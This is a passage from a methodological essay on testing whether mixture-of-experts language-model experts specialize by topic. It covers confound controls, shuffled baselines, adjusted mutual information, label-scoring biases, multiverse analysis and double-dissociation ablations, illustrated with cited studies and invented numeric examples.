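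Word identity is harder to control for. The 3,000 English examples of conjunctions in this study contain only 21 distinct words. A word like "because" is always syntactic, so the category can't vary once the analyst conditions on the word, and the conditional mutual information is zero whatever the network does. Conditioning works only where the same value of the confound occurs in more than one category. Gopinath and colleagues accept that they haven't fully separated category from word identity.

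Zhou and colleagues compared neurons only on common words, which occur in every category, and found that most of the difference between kinds of text remained. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) uses a stricter control, comparing the experts that a model uses while producing one particular token, such as the marker that ends a reply. It finds that these experts still carry information about which problem the model was working on, so token identity can't fully explain routing. Neither result shows that subject matter explains the rest, since texts also differ in format, length and source.

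### Random categories as a baseline

A score also needs comparing with what arbitrary categories would get. The usual method is to shuffle the labels, which keeps the size of each category and breaks its link to the text. The invented expert shows why the way of shuffling matters:

| Labels | Expert's share of "medical" tokens | Expert's share of other tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 35% | 8.75% | 4 |
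| Shuffled among all tokens | 11.4% | 11.4% | 1 |
| Shuffled only within each token type | 35% | 8.75% | 4 |

The real labels have no advantage over labels shuffled within token types, a baseline that keeps the confound, as good control tasks for probes do. A ratio of 4 looks like a strong finding only when compared with the ordinary shuffle.

Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so it is safer to shuffle labels between whole documents than between tokens. To preserve the confound in the shuffled data, the analyst can limit swaps to documents with a similar share of numbers. If no medical document has a share of numbers similar to that of a non-medical document, the analyst can't use the collection to tell whether the finding reflects medical content or numbers.

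Gopinath and colleagues shuffled labels by sentence 1,000 times. The shuffled labels scored 0.0003 on average, compared with 0.115 for the real ones, so sampling luck can't explain the result. They also trained a version of the model whose router kept its random starting weights, and it scored 0.027. Roughly a quarter of the relationship can therefore appear without the router learning anything, presumably because words of different categories already have different hidden states.

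To compare category sets of different sizes, the analyst can build the baseline into the score. Adjusted mutual information is

AMI = (I − expected I) / (maximum I − expected I)

where the expected value is an average over random categories. A score of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. Suppose 10,000 tokens each go to one of 64 equally busy experts. A list of 57 exam subjects scores 0.35 bits and a list of 4 broad fields scores 0.20 bits, so the long list seems to describe the experts better. But chance alone gives the long list about 0.25 bits and the short list about 0.014. With the entropy of the experts (6 bits) as the maximum, the adjusted scores are 0.017 and 0.031, and the short list wins.

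The standard version of this correction keeps the number and sizes of the categories fixed. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) compares it with versions that fix only the number of categories, or neither, and shows that the choice of version can change which groupings look most similar. Fixed sizes are reasonable for a list of subjects, because the analyst decided how much text to include on each one. They make less sense for categories produced by a clustering algorithm, since another run could give very different sizes.

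In *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015), Romano, Nguyen and colleagues recommend adjusted mutual information when the reference categories differ in size and some are small. For large categories of equal size, they prefer the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together.

Testing many experts can also produce findings by chance. With 64 experts and 57 subjects, about 182 of the 3,648 pairs would pass a test at the 5% level even if routing did not depend on subject. Hod and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and sets a stricter cut-off so that, on average, no more than a chosen fraction of the reported findings are false.

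The text used to choose a label shouldn't also be used to test it. Zhou and colleagues therefore split their documents in half. On one half, they picked out neurons whose score for one kind of text was at least twice their score for any other. On the other half, 75–85% of these neurons scored highest for the same kind. That is far above the 11% expected from guessing among nine kinds, but 15–25% of the apparently clear preferences didn't reappear in a new sample from the *same* datasets. Text from new datasets would be a harder test.

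### Scores that favour broad or narrow labels

A label can beat chance and still be too broad or too narrow, and some scores can't detect this. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a label as a prediction of when the unit is active. Recall is then the share of active inputs that carry the label, and precision is the share of labelled inputs that activate the unit. (The two names swap if one treats the unit as a detector of the label.)

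Recall is biased toward labels that are too broad, because applying a label to more inputs can never lower its recall. That is why "pet" and "animal" had the same recall in the pet example. Precision is biased toward labels that are too narrow. If every pet activates the neuron, then every dog does too, so "dog" has the same precision as "pet".

The two tests from the first section check for these biases. The missing-labels test halves the number of inputs that carry a correct label, and the extra-labels test doubles it. A score passes if it drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in each test. Of the 18 scores, only these five passed:

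- correlation
- cosine similarity
- AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against recall
- IoU, the overlap score from the pet example
- F1, which combines precision and recall

Recall never dropped in the extra-labels test, and precision dropped for only 46% of real neurons in the missing-labels test.

Most of the other failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on one input in 1,000. A perfect label has an accuracy of 1, and a label that misses half of the active inputs still has an accuracy of 0.9995, because both are correct on the many inactive inputs. Sampling can also cause failures. Correlation passed the extra-labels test for 99.9% of neurons with ordinary sampling, but for only 60% when half of the sample came from the neuron's strongest activations. Such a sample leaves out most of the inactive inputs that wrongly carry the label, so correlation behaves more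 like recall.

Routing preference isn't among the 18 scores, but it would fail the missing-labels test. If the analyst removes the medical label from a random half of medical tokens, medicine's share of the expert's tokens halves and so does its share of all tokens, so routing preference, the ratio of the two, stays the same. For a given expert, routing preference always ranks labels in the same order as precision, so choosing the label with the highest preference leads to narrow labels.

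The three invented experts from the first section show how the scores differ. That layer received 1,000 tokens, of which 100 were medical.

| Expert | Recall | Precision | F1 for "medical" | F1 for "any text" | Correlation with "medical" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50 medical, 150 other) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| B (30 medical, 0 other) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| C (10 medical, 90 other) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |

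Expert A has a routing preference of 2.5 for medical text, but "medical" scores no better than "any text" as a description of it under F1. Correlation reflects the preference. It is a sensible default because it also performed best overall when Oikarinen and colleagues tested all 18 scores on neurons whose function they already knew.

They describe passing the two tests as necessary but not sufficient. For example, the number expert's correlation with "medical" is about 0.25, almost the same as expert A's, and no choice of score would reveal that numbers are the cause.

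### Running the analysis over many category sets

If several category sets are defensible, the analyst can repeat the analysis with each one. *IPMAN* (2026) traces this idea, called multiverse analysis, to a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues, who proposed repeating an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes a closely related method, specification curve analysis, which sorts the resulting estimates into a curve and shows which choices lie behind each one.

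For the invented expert, the analyst might try categories that are coarser than subjects, finer than subjects, and unrelated to subjects. The expert receives 5% of a text's tokens plus another 0.75 points for each percentage point of numbers and units:

| Category set | Category with the highest share | Numbers and units in it | Share the expert receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad fields | Science and medicine | 25% | 23.75% |
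| Subjects | Medicine | 40% | 35% |
| Medical micro-domains | Laboratory results | 80% | 65% |
| Formats | Tables | 60% | 50% |

The top three labels are nested, so they don't conflict with one another, but "tables" conflicts with them because it includes text from different subjects. The finer categories also help identify text the expert doesn't specialize in. If a tenth of the tokens in patient interviews are numbers, the expert receives 12.5% of the interview tokens, only slightly more than the 11.4% it receives of text in general. An analyst who saw only the 35% figure for medicine would not know that the expert receives a whole branch of medical text at close to its overall rate.

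Averaging such results would be a mistake. In the constructed example earlier, the five category sets gave normalized scores of 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their mean of 0.6 does not describe any property of the network, which follows topic perfectly and ignores format. *IPMAN* distinguishes interpretations centred on the estimates from those centred on the specifications (the combinations of choices behind the estimates), and reports that scholars tend to favour the latter. That preference seems clearly right for categories, because the useful information is which distinctions change the result.

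The spread also depends on which specifications the analyst includes. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) argues that each specification should rest on a causal account that someone is prepared to defend. Applying this rule to three well-known multiverse analyses from social science upheld one verdict of fragility, traced another case of instability to specifications that nobody could justify, and reversed a third verdict. An analyst who adds the mixed categories from the constructed example, such as medical prose with legal tables, can make almost any finding look fragile.

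*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows how much a finding in interpretability can change when the researcher varies the method instead of the categories. The study concerns circuits, sets of connections within a network that are supposed to account for one behaviour, in this case GPT-2's ability to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Mahale took every method option from published software and fixed the plan in advance. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many parts it involves.

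Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. Two specifications picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The circuits pointed to early layers in 48% of cases and to late layers in 44%. When the most influential choice, the measure of a circuit's performance, was held fixed, 59% of pairs still gave different statements.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Real circuits disagreed in 73% of pairs when Mahale pooled all sizes, but in only 27% when he compared circuits with the same number of connections. Random circuits disagreed in 68% of pairs when pooled and 42% at equal sizes, so pooling made them look more consistent than real circuits when they were less consistent. Pooling category sets with different numbers of categories can mislead in the same way, so an analyst should compare sets of similar size first.

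More than half of the specifications produced no circuit. The share without one ranged from 0.3% under one performance measure to 78% under another, so the remaining specifications are not an even sample of the original options. The study covers only one model and one task, so 73% isn't an estimate for interpretability in general.

### Double dissociation

The tests so far measure where tokens are routed. To find out whether the model depends on the expert to process medical text, the analyst has to remove the expert and measure how much performance drops on every category, including those where no one expects a drop.

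Suppose removing the medical experts raises the loss by 0.6 nats on medicine and by 0.1 on law. Those experts may specialize in medicine, or medicine may be easier to disrupt. If removing the legal experts also raises the loss by 0.6 on medicine and 0.1 on law, the second explanation is better. If it instead raises the loss on law and barely changes it on medicine, the result is a double dissociation, which rules out the second explanation.

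The test also needs random removals of the same size from the same layers. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) spreads its removals proportionally across layers and components, so that damage to one critical layer can't explain the result. This comparison is not enough on its own. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a domain's top neurons hurt the matching task more than a random removal did in 94 of 96 combinations of neuron set and task, but without the mismatched tasks, we can't check for a double dissociation.

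A double dissociation requires two removals and two measures, with each removal doing more damage on a different measure. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) removes units associated with Broca's aphasia, which makes speech halting and ungrammatical, or with Wernicke's aphasia, which leaves it fluent but often meaningless. In OLMo, an ordinary model, both removals soon lowered a clinical language score to a similar low level. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, the score fell faster after the Wernicke removals. That is a difference in the amount of damage on one measure, so it does not show a double dissociation. The localizer for reasoning about other minds failed more clearly, because units chosen for arithmetic mattered more for false-belief questions than the units it selected.

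A finding can also fail to hold when the task changes. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looks for sets of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose removal produces a given disorder. It runs this search on two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. The sets found on the two tasks share heads, but removing a set found on one task rarely produces the same disorder on the other.

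A claim of specialization requires testing whether circuits found for one category also work on the others. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models a copying task and sorted its tokens into four bands by how often they appear in the training text. The circuits they found for rare and common tokens had clearly different connections, but when they ran each circuit on every band, the connections unique to one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits also differed between repeated searches on the same band. They call this misleading appearance of separate machinery phantom specialization.

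Mahale reports that different circuits for one behaviour are not interchangeable, because they get different examples right. Mahale changed the search method and compared the circuits' answers one by one, while Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and compared average accuracy and internal activations. The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because two circuits can have the same accuracy and still make different mistakes.

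A failed dissociation doesn't prove that the medical experts lack a medical function. Suppose two experts can each do the same medical work. Removing either one barely raises the loss on medical text, but removing both raises it by 0.6 nats. Testing experts one at a time would find no specialist, although the pair is highly specialized. The analyst can remove larger groups, but a layer of 64 experts has 2,016 pairs and more than 4 billion groups of eight, so the analyst needs other evidence to choose which groups to try. Large groups are also more likely to include experts that every category needs. Removing the medical group would then harm performance on every category, even if most of its members served only medicine.

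Even a successful dissociation can be mislabeled. If medical text is full of numbers and legal text is full of citations, removing a number expert and a citation expert in turn would produce a double dissociation between medicine and law. To catch this error, the analyst needs categories that separate medical content from numbers, such as engineering manuals, which have many numbers but no medicine, and patient interviews, which discuss medicine but use few numbers.

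### Cost and limits

Most of these tests take little compute once the analyst has saved the routing decisions, because changing the categories only means counting the same tokens again. Mahale got 15,840 specifications from 1,320 circuit searches by reusing each search twelve times. Calculating the expected mutual information exactly can be slow for large tables, but *FastAMI* (2023) estimates it by random sampling. Getting labelled text usually takes more effort, since every new category set needs labels and existing datasets often don't provide the most useful sets.

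Ablation takes more computation. Ablating six groups of experts and 20 random groups of the same size, one at a time, produces 26 damaged models, and testing each on six categories takes 156 evaluations. Repeating the training takes even more computation, but only some claims require it. Gopinath and colleagues trained each version of their 86-million-parameter model twice. When English and German were mixed from the start, the mutual information for English was 0.646 in one run and 0.078 in the other, while German went from 0.112 to 0.213. A claim based on the first run alone, that this way of training makes routing specialize in English, would have depended on chance. A claim about one finished model doesn't need a second run, so it can be tested on large models that hardly anyone could afford to retrain.

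Testing can't rule out a confound that nobody has thought of. Conditioning on more properties doesn't solve this, because each one divides the text into smaller groups, until the groups have too few tokens or the category no longer varies within them.

A finding of no specialization needs its own check, because the test may be too weak to detect specialization that exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that their comparison could reliably detect a difference in accuracy only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. As a positive control, they also trained small networks on a task with two rules, confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and showed that their method could tell the two apart.

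Many uses don't require the whole sequence. An engineer who wants to keep the most-used experts in fast memory while a hospital's model processes clinical notes only needs to know which experts those notes activate. Whether the cause is medicine or numbers doesn't matter, as long as future notes resemble the sample. A hospital that wants to delete experts can test the smaller model directly on its own notes. In both cases, it's enough to report that expert 12 received 35% of the tokens in a named collection of clinical notes and 8.75% of those in a named collection of other text. Someone who plans to delete expert 12 to stop a model from giving medical advice needs much more evidence, because the deletion might leave the advice intact and ruin the model's arithmetic.
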